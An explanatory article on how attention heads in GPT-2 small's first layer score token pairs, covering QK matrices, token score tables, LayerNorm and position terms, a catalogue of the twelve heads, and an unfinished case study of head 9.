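# What token embeddings reveal about attention heads, and why the mechanism is hard to determine

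## How an attention head scores pairs of tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current ones are transformers, which are distinguished by a mechanism called attention. At each point in a text, the network computes how much information to copy from each earlier point. Units called attention heads do this copying. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers with twelve heads in each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which computations a trained network performs, often study it. Heads suit this work because the arithmetic inside one can be written on a single line.

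For a head in the first layer, anyone who has the model's weights can use this short formula to compute which tokens the head favours for every possible query token, without running the model on any text. But the formula alone doesn't explain what the head compares to produce those preferences, which is harder to find out because it depends on how the model arranges its vocabulary in embedding space. All the cases that follow bear on how much one must know about that arrangement before a head's preferences count as explained.

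### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic supplied much of the vocabulary used here in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which analyzed transformers with at most two layers. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same word can be cut differently depending on what comes before it. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph".

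GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model stores a token embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned in training. These vectors are the rows of a table, W_E, and the space they lie in is called the embedding space. A smaller table holds a position embedding for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy in the text. GPT-2 adds each token's embedding to the embedding for its position.

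That sum is the first value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Within a layer, the attention heads copy information from other positions, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Before each of these two steps, LayerNorm standardizes the vector by subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into logits, one number per vocabulary token. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L1H5 is the sixth head of the second layer.

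The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Related words in GPT-2 small score lower than one might guess. The blog post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, a hand analysis of the model's first attention layer, gives 0.72 for "car" and "cars" and 0.65 for "big" and "large".

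A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the vector space. If there is a direction for "plural", the vectors of plural words extend further along it than those of singular words. Which directions count as features is partly a matter of choice. The same post gives the example of the whole numbers below 16 in binary, which can be described with four features, one for each binary digit, or sixteen, one for each number. Both sets are complete, but the set of four is the one that helps in understanding how a circuit calculates with the numbers.

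### Queries, keys and scores

At the position that is doing the looking, a head multiplies the normalised vector from the residual stream by a matrix W_Q, which gives the query. At every position it could read from, it multiplies the vector by another matrix, W_K, which gives a key. In GPT-2 small, queries and keys have 64 entries each. The attention score of a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key. With x_i for the vector at the looking position and x_j for the vector at the other, both written as rows, and with biases left aside for the moment, the score is

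x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ

where ᵀ marks a transpose and W_QK, the QK matrix, is the product W_Q W_Kᵀ.

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, gives a short proof that multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix leaves every score unchanged if the keys are transformed to compensate. There is therefore no point in asking what any single entry of a query stands for. The formula is also a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of its two vectors separately. If the vectors are sums of parts, the score is a sum with one term for each pairing of a part on the query side with a part on the key side.

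A made-up model with two-dimensional embeddings and three tokens shows the arithmetic. Let *cat* be (1, 1), *dog* (1, −1) and *Paris* (−1, 0), and let the QK matrix have 1 in the upper left corner, −1 in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. The score is then the product of the two first entries minus the product of the two second entries. For *cat* looking at *dog* that makes 1 × 1 − 1 × (−1) = 2. The nine scores are:

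| Looking token | *cat* | *dog* | *Paris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| *dog* | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| *Paris* | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For each animal, the head scores the other animal highest and the animal itself lower. The term "embedding preference" refers to a regular pattern of this kind and doesn't imply that the head wants anything.

*Cat* and *dog* score highest with each other even though their embeddings are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, so the scores do not follow cosine similarity. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) rewrites the score in a way that explains this. The QK matrix first transforms one of the two vectors, and the score is then the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Here the matrix turns *cat*, (1, 1), into (1, −1), which is the vector for *dog*. A head whose QK matrix left vectors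 unchanged would favour similar tokens, but for any other head, similarity between the original embeddings is a poor guide to the score.

In this example *cat* and *dog* give each other the same score, but the two scores need not match. With a 1 in the upper right corner of the matrix instead of a 0, *cat* gives *dog* a score of 1 while *dog* gives *cat* a score of 3. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) splits every QK matrix into a symmetric part, which gives the same score in both directions, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the two tokens swap roles. The antisymmetric part contributes zero when the two tokens are the same, so the symmetric part alone determines the score a token gives to another occurrence of itself.

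### From scores to attention

Softmax turns scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all candidates, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The candidates are the current position and the earlier ones. A causal mask removes later positions because a model that predicts the next token must not be able to read it. GPT-2 divides each score by 8, the square root of 64, before applying softmax, but the toy model does not.

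Suppose the text is *Paris dog cat*. At *cat*, the scores for *Paris*, *dog* and *cat* are −1, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.042, 0.844 and 0.114. At *dog*, one position earlier, only *Paris* and *dog* are available. The token that *dog* scores highest has not appeared yet, and *dog* attends to itself with a weight of 0.731. This is very common in real text, because the vocabulary is so large that the best match for a given token is usually absent. Most of an attention pattern can therefore reflect what the head does when there is no good match.

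Now add 5 to every score in the *cat* row. The weights do not change, because the same factor appears above and below the fraction line:

e^(s_j + c) / Σ_k e^(s_k + c) = e^c e^(s_j) / (e^c Σ_k e^(s_k)) = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

Only differences between scores in the same row affect attention. In the *cat* row, *dog* scores 2 more than *cat*, so *dog* receives e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. The score of 2 for *cat* looking at *dog* and the score of 1 for *Paris* looking at *Paris* don't show which attraction is stronger, because adding the same number to every score in a row changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues list this among the technical problems of reading such scores and see no clearly right way to normalise one row against another. Adding a number to a whole column does change where the head attends, because it changes one token's score relative to the others for every query.

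The same cancellation makes the key bias redundant. GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector to its queries and another to its keys. The dot product of a query with the key bias is the same for every key position, so it adds a constant to the row of scores, which softmax removes. The query bias does matter, because its dot product with a key depends on the key. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) concluded that switching off the key bias has no effect. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür tested this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) by replacing the key biases of trained models with zeros, ones, tens and random numbers between −5 and 5. The final internal states for 100 sentences changed by no more than rounding error. On a sentiment task, a version of RoBERTa kept its accuracy of 96.4 per cent with random key biases, but fell to 70.1 per cent with random query biases. GPT-2 small,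 trained from scratch without key biases, reached the same loss as with them.

### The token score table and its counterpart

The simplest models that Elhage and colleagues studied with attention in them have one layer and no MLP. There the vectors that a head compares are just token embeddings (position aside), and a single product gives the scores for all pairs:

W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ

This is the token score table, with a row for each looking token and a column for each token looked at. (Elhage and colleagues store embeddings as columns, so in their notation the transpose is on the left.) The three-by-three grid above is a small example. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

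A separate computation determines what the head writes after attending. A value matrix W_V compresses the vector at the attended position to a few dozen numbers, and an output matrix W_O expands them and adds the result to the residual stream at the looking position. The product of these matrices, W_OV, is the core of the OV circuit, as W_QK is the core of the QK circuit. Each entry in its table, W_E W_OV W_U, gives the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token.

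Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, so all of attention's nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights.

Together the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the pair makes more likely. A head may raise the probability of "mind" when it attends from "in" back to "keep", and of "bay" when it attends from "at" back to "keep". Because the OV circuit's effect depends on the attended token and not on the current one, the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors were common in the models. Most heads were simpler. In one model, ten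 of the twelve heads were largely copying heads, which raise the probability that the attended token itself comes next.

Elhage and colleagues found that both tables together left no algorithmic mystery in a one-layer model. They compared this understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database, and thought the tables contained far too much to hold in one's head without further work on summarising them. The comparison also applies to what follows, because a token score table lists all of a head's preferences without summarising them.

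### Why the first layer is special

Layer-0 heads compute their scores before any information has moved between positions, so the vector at each position encodes only the token there and its position number. A layer-0 score therefore depends only on the two tokens and their positions, and the token score table covers nearly everything that the tokens' identities contribute.

One layer later, token embeddings alone are not enough to compute the scores. The induction head, discovered by Elhage and colleagues, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. If "blue whale" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "blue", the head attends to "whale". This works because a head in the previous layer has copied "blue" into the residual stream at the position of "whale", and the key there includes that information. A table computed from the embeddings of "blue"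 and "whale" would miss this match.

For any head after layer 0, the token score table is only one of several terms in the attention score, because the residual stream also contains what earlier heads and MLPs have added. Some later studies recover part of what is missing by using a processed embedding, which is the token embedding plus the first MLP's output on it. The method that works for heads doesn't work for the MLP itself, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function that no single matrix can represent.

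### The six parts of a first-layer score

Even in layer 0 of GPT-2, the head compares sums of token and position embeddings, and LayerNorm has already acted on them. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out the full expression. Every step of LayerNorm except the division by the standard deviation is a fixed linear operation or a fixed addition, so they fold those steps into the head's own matrices and biases. The key bias drops out for the reason given above. With e for token embeddings, p for position embeddings, σ for the standard deviation at each position and b for the query bias multiplied by W_Kᵀ, the score is

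(e_i + p_i) W_QK (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j

and multiplying out gives six terms.

| Term | Numerator | Divided by | What it depends on, apart from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with token | e_i W_QK e_jᵀ | σ_i σ_j | the two tokens |
| Position with position | p_i W_QK p_jᵀ | σ_i σ_j | the two places |
| Position with token | p_i W_QK e_jᵀ | σ_i σ_j | the looking place and the token looked at |
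| Token with position | e_i W_QK p_jᵀ | σ_i σ_j | the looking token and the place looked at |
| Key token alone | b e_jᵀ | σ_j | the token looked at |
| Key position alone | b p_jᵀ | σ_j | the place looked at |

*simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* reaches the same result but starts with more terms. It splits the query and the key into four parts each (token, position, LayerNorm bias, and the head's own bias), which gives sixteen products. Eight of them have a constant on the key side, so they cancel in the softmax. Merging the two biases on the query side reduces the other eight to Kamoda and colleagues' six.

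The token score table is the numerator of the token-with-token term. Kamoda and colleagues measured how much each term matters by removing them one at a time, recomputing the attention weights and checking how much the distribution changed. In the two heads they discuss most closely, L0H1 and L0H7, the token-with-token term had a large effect, but so did the position-with-position term and both of the terms that depend on the key alone. The two mixed terms mattered less. So even where it works best, a reading "from embeddings alone" omits the tendency to attend to nearby tokens, which comes from the position terms. It also omits any tendency to attend to certain tokens regardless of the current token, unless one computes the key-token term as well.

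The scale factor σ_i is the same for a whole row. It stretches or shrinks the differences between keys, which makes attention sharper or flatter. Because it does not divide the key-only terms, it also changes their weight relative to the other terms. The scale factor σ_j varies from key to key, so it can change how the keys in a row rank. Rare tokens in GPT-2 have embeddings with a larger variance (Kamoda and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.63 between variance and frequency), so a table built from raw embeddings exaggerates the scores of rare tokens in both directions. LayerNorm removes most of this exaggeration. It also makes the first position in a text exceptional, because the position embedding there has an unusually large variance and leaves the token a smaller share of the normalised vector.

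The blog post approximates the scales with averages, which made the scores in its worked example 0.5 to 1 too low throughout. The post argues that the correction is nearly constant within each component, so comparisons within a component still hold. That seems reasonable for ranking tokens, but less so for predicting exact attention weights.

The six terms depend on how GPT-2 handles position, so they change in models that handle it differently. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. O'Desky explains that position then enters the bilinear form itself, so each distance between two tokens has its own token score table. ALiBi uses one table for all distances and subtracts a fixed penalty that grows with distance. Several recent models have also dropped biases from their linear layers, which removes the two key-only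 terms.

### Preference, mechanism and purpose

Three questions about a head are easy to confuse: what it prefers, how it computes that preference, and what the behaviour is for. The blog post separates them for one head of layer 0, under "What is it doing", "How is it doing this" and "Why is it doing this", and each needs different evidence. The token score table shows what the head prefers, within the limits just described. Explaining the mechanism means identifying which properties of the two vectors the head compares, and how it compares them to produce that preference.

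The table of scores does not determine the toy head's mechanism. The head's embeddings suggest that the first entry separates animals from places, the second tells *cat* from *dog*, and the head raises the score when the first entries agree and lowers it when the second entries agree. On this description, the head matches different members of the same category. But another model gives the same nine scores with *cat* as (1, 0), *dog* as (0, 1), *Paris* as (−½, −½), and a QK matrix that has zeros on the diagonal and 2 in the other two corners. For that model, the natural description is that one entry stands for *cat*, the other stands for *dog*, and the head pairs the two like a dictionary of associated words, without using categories.

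The two models differ only by a change of coordinates, so no further score could decide between the descriptions, but the rest of the vocabulary could. If *horse*, *cow* and a hundred other animals all have a first entry near 1 in the original coordinates, and places all have a negative first entry, then the category account describes something general about the model, but if *cat* and *dog* share that entry by accident, the account fits only those two words. Listing the features present in queries and, separately, those present in keys would not be enough either. As *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out, that leaves open which keys matter to which queries, and the score consists entirely of such interactions.

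A head's purpose is even harder to infer from the weights. Attending from *cat* to *dog* might help a model track the topic, predict that "pets" comes next, or avoid repeating "cat". The OV table narrows the possibilities because it lists the next tokens that the head promotes after attending. Whether promoting them improves the model's predictions depends on the texts in which *cat* and *dog* occur together, so checking this requires the kind of text the model trained on.

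## Reading the first layer of GPT-2 small from its embeddings

The blog post *Simply reverse engineering*, already cited for its split of the attention score, describes what each of the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer attends to. Its author worked by hand from the weights. Running text through the model and collecting the passages to which each component responds most strongly would have been easier, but the author worried that patterns found that way might come from the texts and that they reveal little about how the model produces them. Reading the weights showed what each head in the layer prefers to attend to but revealed far fewer mechanisms, because explaining how a head computes its scores requires knowing which properties of words GPT-2's embeddings encode, and in which directions.

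### What the embedding matrix contains

In many word embeddings, differences between vectors carry meaning. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give a vector close to "queen". In GPT-2 small, the result moves towards "queen" but stays closer to "king". Tokens that lie along the remaining gap show an association with bees on the "queen" side and with Jordan, a country that has a king, on the other, so the embeddings of the two words evidently differ in more than gender. The arithmetic works better with plainer words. Adding the difference between "houses" and "house" to "car" gives a vector whose nearest token is "cars". Even this shift is not purely a plural, because "houses" is also a verb, and verbs such as "protects" lie in the same direction.

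The embeddings hold some factual knowledge in the same form. When the author shifted the vector for "Merkel" from Germany towards other countries, "Merkel" remained the nearest token, but the nearest five always included a contemporary politician from the new country. When the author added up the embeddings of the nouns in a question about who leads Germany's government, "Merkel" was the 32nd nearest token, behind only synonyms of those nouns and closely related words. The author takes this as evidence that the vector for "Merkel" is a sum of components such as person, leadership and Germany.

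A head's QK matrix acts on the whole vocabulary, so explaining it requires directions that mean the same thing for all tokens. Singular value decomposition is a standard way to look for them. It finds perpendicular directions in a matrix, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on GPT-2 small in December 2021. The first direction almost coincides with the average of all token embeddings, which is far from zero. The next two separate tokens that begin with a space from tokens that do not. The researcher found the leading directions surprisingly readable, but could not turn them into a complete set of interpretable axes. There is no strong reason to expect such a set, since a property such as "plural" need not be perpendicular to other properties or account for much of the variation.

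Even for word frequency, the Redwood notes give three candidates rather than one agreed direction: coordinate 138 of the embedding, the length of the embedding vector, and the first singular direction. All three appear to track how common a token is, and they correlate with one another to varying degrees. If a head scored rare tokens higher, the table of scores alone wouldn't show which of the three it was using.

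The notes also describe a crowded spot in the embedding space containing fragments of web pages and other machine-readable files, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". The researcher's best guess is that these strings were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model. Pairs of these tokens can have nearly parallel vectors, which produces extreme values in any comparison across the whole vocabulary. The blog post reports hardly any pairs of ordinary words with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

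### Separating position from token

The token part of the first layer's input can be studied alone only if the position part does not interfere much with it. In GPT-2 small, the two occupy largely different coordinates. When each of the 768 coordinates of the position embedding is plotted against position, the most active ones show two main shapes: straight lines, and waves that repeat every 512 positions. Many coordinates carry nearly the same information. The 50 or so most active ones lie almost entirely within the 100 singular directions that contribute least to the token embeddings. The Redwood notes also report that position information is concentrated in a distinct cluster of coordinates where the token embeddings vary little.

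The author then tested the separation by setting parts of the two tables to zero and measuring the loss, the model's average prediction error. This step does require running the model on text. Restricting the position embedding to its 60 most active coordinates left the loss almost unchanged. Deleting the token embeddings from the 30 coordinates most used for position lowered the loss, which is surprising because training should already have found any such improvement. The author's explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same token table at the input and the output, since its unembedding matrix W_U is the transpose of W_E. Token information in those coordinates adds noise to position at the input but is useful at the output. The author changed only the input side, which training could not do because the two matrices share their weights.

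On this evidence, about 55 coordinates carry position, about 670 carry token information, and the remaining 40 or so make little difference. The author could therefore treat position and token as two weakly interacting modules.

They still interact through LayerNorm, which divides the whole vector by one standard deviation. If the two parts occupy separate coordinates, their variances add:

σ² ≈ σ²_token + σ²_position

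For the token part, the author kept each token's own variance and replaced the position variance with its average. For the position part, the author did the reverse. Each part then has a fixed scale, so a single matrix product gives all the token scores.

This averaging made the scores in the worked example 0.5 to 1 too low. The interaction between positions 88 and 90 contributed 15.15 to the score. The tokens at those positions, " 19" and " century", have embeddings with less variance than average, so dividing by the average scale made this component too small. Alex Gibson reports in *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* that the LayerNorm scale stays between 0.15 and 0.175. A value in the middle of that range is wrong by at most 8 per cent, or 1.2 for a component of 15, so we should expect an error of the size seen in the example.

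As the author argues, a nearly constant correction within each component preserves rankings. But because the correction multiplies the component, it still changes the component's weight relative to the others. The token score table remains fairly reliable, because its entries already include each token's own variance and omit only the variation between positions, which is small after the first hundred or so. The balance between a token's identity and its distance is less certain.

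How much an error of 1 affects attention depends on whether the plotted scores include GPT-2's division by 8, which the post's formulas leave out. If the scores also leave it out, an error of 1 changes the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of at most 1.13. If they include it, the factor can reach 2.7. Gibson later refined the split by using the scale at the looking position. In the six heads tested, the resulting attention pattern typically differed from the true one by about 5 per cent of the total attention.

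### How far back a preference can reach

How much of the token score table matters in practice depends on position. For most heads in the first layer, the term that depends only on the key's position rises in a nearly straight line from the start of the text to the end. A head can't attend to later tokens, so this slope acts as a distance penalty, lowering the score by about the same amount for each step back.

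Suppose token A stands at position a and token B at a later position b. Call their token scores t_A and t_B, and the slope m. The head gives A the higher total score only if

t_A − t_B > m (b − a)

so an advantage of x points is used up after x/m positions. For head 0 (all the heads here belong to layer 0, so head 0 means L0H0), the position term at position 500 is more than 20 points higher than at position 150. That makes a slope of at least 0.057 per position. A token that scores 3 points above a rival can therefore be at most about 50 positions further back before the rival overtakes it.

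The distance penalty doesn't apply to the current token, so an earlier token gets more attention than the current one only if its score before the penalty is higher by more than the penalty.

Comparing the slope with the spread of a head's token scores gives a rough idea of how far back the head attends. Heads 3 and 7 have much steeper slopes than the rest, and head 4 has a somewhat steeper one, so these three attend only to the last few tokens unless a match scores very high. Head 5 has no such upward slope, and its position term favours the first position in the text.

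Two other terms adjust the slope. The term that pairs the looking position with the key position is smaller. In head 0, at looking position 500, it favours places around position 150 by about 3 points, far too little to offset the 20. It makes the slope steeper closer to the looking position. The term that pairs the looking token with the key position has little effect for most tokens, and for the others it makes the whole slope steeper or shallower. Head 5 is the only head where the looking token can change the overall shape.

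### Sorting two and a half billion scores

If position is ignored, each head has a table of 50,257 by 50,257 token scores. An image of every thirtieth row and column of head 3's table showed little except that tokens tend to score high with themselves. Learning more from the table required a way to choose which entries to look at.

The author's main method was to sort the query tokens by the variance of their scores. If a query token gives every key nearly the same score, the head's attention hardly depends on which tokens came before. If the variance is large, the head distinguishes strongly between keys, and the highest-scoring keys are the ones it attends to most. Variance is also a suitable measure because adding a constant to a whole row changes neither the variance nor the softmax output.

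Two figures summarise how a head responds to repetition. The self-rank is a query token's own place among all keys when they are sorted by their scores for that query. The other figure is the correlation between scores and cosine similarity. In the toy model with *cat*, *dog* and *Paris*, the scores in the *cat* row are 0, 2 and −1, so *cat* ranks second for itself. *Dog* also ranks second for itself and *Paris* ranks first, so the average self-rank is 1.67. The correlation with cosine similarity over the nine pairs is 0.47, even though *cat* and *dog* both have higher scores for each other than for themselves. A positive correlation therefore doesn't establish that a head gives exact repeats the highest scores, so it helps to have both figures.

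The table was also sorted the other way, by choosing a key token and ranking later tokens by the score they would give it. Softmax never makes this comparison, but it helped in finding examples and gave much more readable lists for some heads.

### What the twelve heads prefer

The author is most confident about heads 3, 4 and 7, which complete split words. When the current token is a later piece of a word, these heads give high scores to pieces that could come before it, as "R" comes before "alph" in "Ralph". Their steep slopes are consistent with this, because the earlier piece is nearly always right next to the current one. Most of the pieces that score high in one of these heads also score high in another, though each head covers some parts of the vocabulary better. An automatic test for this behaviour came later.

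Head 6 seems to do something similar for foreign and invented names, such as "Westeros", and for programming syntax. Its slope is shallower, which would suit code, where brackets can enclose a long passage. For ordinary English words it also favours plausible beginnings, but much less precisely. The author describes the specialisation in names and syntax as a guess.

Heads 1, 5 and 10 favour earlier copies of the current token or tokens very similar to it. In heads 1 and 5, token scores vary widely compared with the position term, so only close matches can compete with the current token for attention, and position then ranks the matches. The author concludes from the position graphs that head 1 favours the latest copy and head 5 the first. Head 10's token scores vary less, so more of its attention goes to tokens that are merely similar. When the current token is a personal pronoun, the head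 favours words the pronoun could refer to over another copy of the pronoun.

The same-token heads are the closest to being explained. According to the Redwood notes, almost every GPT-2 token has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token, so a QK matrix that left embeddings roughly unchanged would produce these heads' preference for identical tokens. The matrix can't leave embeddings entirely unchanged, because queries and keys have only 64 entries, so each head compares embeddings along at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. The study does not identify which ones. Similarity doesn't explain attention between the pieces of a split word, such as "R" and "alph", which aren't similar as words. The matrix has to convert one piece into something that matches the other, and it might do this through properties that many word endings share or by storing particular pairs.

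Heads 0, 2 and 8 are harder to interpret. The author thinks they favour nearby words that settle what the current token means. For example, the token " Aber" occurs almost only in "Abercrombie", from the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch, and "Aberforth", a minor Harry Potter character. Head 2 gives high scores to words that would appear near one or the other. The three heads cover different subjects, with some overlap. Head 0 covers sport and programming, head 2 covers fiction and geography, and head 8 covers cars and drugs. The author got clear lists for these heads only by starting from the key tokens, and how the heads divide up the vocabulary remained an open question.

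Head 11 had the least readable structure. The scores for one query token, " Edition", have a variance of about 100, twice that of the next token. The lower-case " edition" ranks the keys in a similar order, but its scores are ordinary in size. Many of the other high-variance tokens concern games or fiction, so the author tentatively places head 11 with the context heads. Head 9 is in its own group because it favours words related to the current token but avoids the token itself.

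The token score table can also mislead about a head's general preferences, because it leaves out the key-token term, which is part of the full score. In head 7, for example, " in" has a high score in the table for every query token, 15.2 on average. For most heads, the key-token term is lower for tokens with higher average scores. It largely cancels these averages in heads 0, 2, 8 and 11, and more than cancels them in head 7.

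Attention also depends on the current token's position in the text. In every head except 5 and 11, attention favours common tokens when the current token is early in the text and gradually shifts towards rare tokens at later positions. The author could not explain this pattern but suspects that it reflects some general structure in the training data.

### How firm the labels are

Each label is one person's interpretation of lists of high-scoring tokens, taken mostly from the query tokens with the largest variance. The labels therefore describe how a head behaves where it discriminates most, which may differ from how it behaves on an ordinary word. Gibson's grouping of the same twelve heads provides a check because it starts from different evidence. Gibson first computed each head's positional pattern, which is how the head would distribute its attention if every token in the text were identical,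 and then looked at how token identity changes that attention.

| Heads | Label in the hand catalogue | Gibson's label |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Completing split words | Detecting known sequences of tokens |
| 1, 5 | Same token | Same token |
| 0, 2, 8 | Words that clarify the context | Context |
| 6 | Completing unusual names and code | Context |
| 10 | Same token | Context, with some attention to repeats |
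| 9 | A group of its own | Context |
| 11 | Perhaps context | Uncertain |

The two groupings agree on eight heads. The classification of heads 3, 4 and 7 looks secure, since Gibson also found that they attend mainly to the previous five tokens. Head 10 is borderline. In *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, Gibson counts it among the heads that attend to repeated tokens, but reports that only about 25 per cent of its attention goes to them. The same post describes head 11 as attending almost evenly to every token in the text, which may be why its token scores revealed so little.

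Gibson also found that head 5 spreads its attention roughly evenly over all earlier copies of a token, with a slight decline over distance. This conflicts with the earlier conclusion that head 5 favours the first copy. That conclusion came from the graph of the position term, which is less reliable for head 5 than for any other head because head 5 is the only one in which the looking token can change the term's shape.

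The two readings agree on heads 0, 2 and 8 but differ on what "context" means. In the hand reading, these heads pick out particular words that help to interpret the current token. In Gibson's reading, six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) average over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that depend only modestly on the current token. Together they would record which words occurred recently, but not their order. Gibson used this simplification to predict the activity of neurons in the first MLP, including one that responds to religious text. The predictions followed the overall course of the activity but were off by about 0.5 at individual points.

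Both readings could be right, but for different tokens. The hand catalogue uses the query tokens with the largest variance, such as " Edition", while Gibson fixed the current token as " the" for most calculations. A head might average over many context words when the current token is " the" but attend mainly to a few when it is " Aber". Gibson notes that heads 0 and 2 vary most with the current token and that the assumption of a fixed token needs more investigation.

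Gibson's analysis also exposes a limit on what the weights can show by themselves. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates each first-layer head by its positional pattern together with adjustments for token identity. If p_i is the weight that position i receives from the pattern, and f_i the factor by which the token there raises or lowers it, the head's attention to position i is

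p_i f_i / Σ_j p_j f_j

The weights determine every p and f, but the sum in the denominator depends on which tokens are in the text. If the tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of the sum would be Σ_j p_j² times the variance of f. For a head that spreads its pattern evenly over m positions, Σ_j p_j² equals 1/m, so a broad head has a stable denominator, which Gibson could estimate from a single sample text. Heads 3, 4 and 7 concentrate on a few positions and their token factors vary widely, so their denominators change sharply from one position to the next. The score table can therefore show that head 7 favours one word piece over another, but how much attention that piece gets depends on the few tokens around it.

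## Head 9 of the first layer, whose preference is known and whose mechanism is not

In the handmade catalogue of GPT-2 small's first layer, L0H9 is the only head in its group because it gives high scores to words related to the current token and low scores to the token itself. The author could describe this preference and guess at its purpose, but could not explain how the head computes it.

### What the hand study found

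The first sign of something unusual in head 9 was the self-rank, a token's own place among its keys, which averages 49,125 out of 50,257. The average distance from the bottom is therefore only 1,132 places. A token with a self-rank in the upper half is at least 25,000 places from the bottom, so at most 4.5 per cent of the vocabulary can be in that half. This means the low scores for repeats extend across nearly the whole vocabulary.

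A head whose QK matrix multiplied embeddings by −1 would also rank repeats last, because it would give the least similar tokens the highest scores. But the correlation between head 9's scores and cosine similarity is only −0.18, so head 9 does something else. A linear relation with similarity accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in its scores.

For some kinds of word, the highest-scoring keys belong to the same broad category as the query token but to a different subcategory. A place name scores highest with places in other countries, and a name from *Star Wars* scores highest with names from other fiction. Places and sports teams came up especially often in the author's lists.

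The author also sorted all 2.5 billion token pairs by cosine similarity to see how the score changes with similarity. The average score is highest near a similarity of 0.5 and falls sharply above it. The author ignored the range from 0.85 to 1, which mostly contains the leftover machine-readable strings described earlier. "Car" and "cars" have a similarity of 0.72, so a peak at 0.5 means that the score is highest for words that are clearly related but aren't variants of each other.

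This curve is hard to reconcile with the negative correlation. Near-synonyms such as "big" and "large" reach only 0.65, so few pairs can lie above 0.5. If the average score rose steadily up to 0.5, the correlation over the same pairs should be positive. The curve may not rise steadily at low similarities, or the author may have computed the correlation separately for each query token and then averaged, whereas the curve pools all query tokens. In the second case, some of the rise towards 0.5 could come from query tokens that have both more similar neighbours and higher scores for every key. Such differences between query tokens do not affect attention. The lists of top-scoring keys avoid this problem because each comes from a single row.

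### A guess about the purpose

The author guesses that head 9 finds the scope of a text. A text that mentions Winnipeg and no distant place is probably something like a local news article, but if Tunis came up recently, the text is more likely to concern the whole world, with Winnipeg as one example. Attention from "Winnipeg" to "Tunis", but not to a second Canadian city, would help the model tell these cases apart.

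Other purposes would explain the preference equally well. For example, the head might collect information that the current token doesn't supply. The residual stream at "Winnipeg" already contains the embedding of "Winnipeg", so copying information from an earlier "Winnipeg" or a closely related token would add little. Distinguishing between these purposes requires examining the OV circuit, but the hand study covers only attention scores.

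Later work narrows the possibilities slightly. Gibson groups head 9 with the heads that average over roughly the last 50 tokens, which suits either purpose. The head is unlikely to be for completing split words, since it scored 0.40 on Kamoda and colleagues' automatic test for that behaviour, where chance is 0.5.

### Three mechanisms that produce the same curve

The author wrote only that explaining how the head works would take a better understanding of the token embedding. The curve alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because quite different mechanisms can produce it. The three accounts below are made-up illustrations, not results from the hand study, and are simplified so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

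In the first account, the head rewards a shared category and penalises shared individuality. Suppose that each embedding is the sum of two perpendicular parts of length 1: a category part c, which all places have in common, and an individual part u, which belongs to one token. If the head gives the category parts a weight of 1 and the individual parts a weight of −2, the score is

c_i · c_j − 2 (u_i · u_j)

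If the individual parts of different tokens are also perpendicular, a token scores 1 − 2 = −1 with itself, 1 with other members of its category and 0 with everything else. Two members of a category have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the curve peaks there.

In GPT-2, the individual parts could not all be perpendicular, because head 9's queries and keys have only 64 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Some individual parts must overlap, and those of two Canadian cities might well overlap more than those of a Canadian and a Tunisian city. The penalty then extends to close relatives:

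| Query and key | Overlap of category parts | Overlap of individual parts | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winnipeg", "Winnipeg" | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
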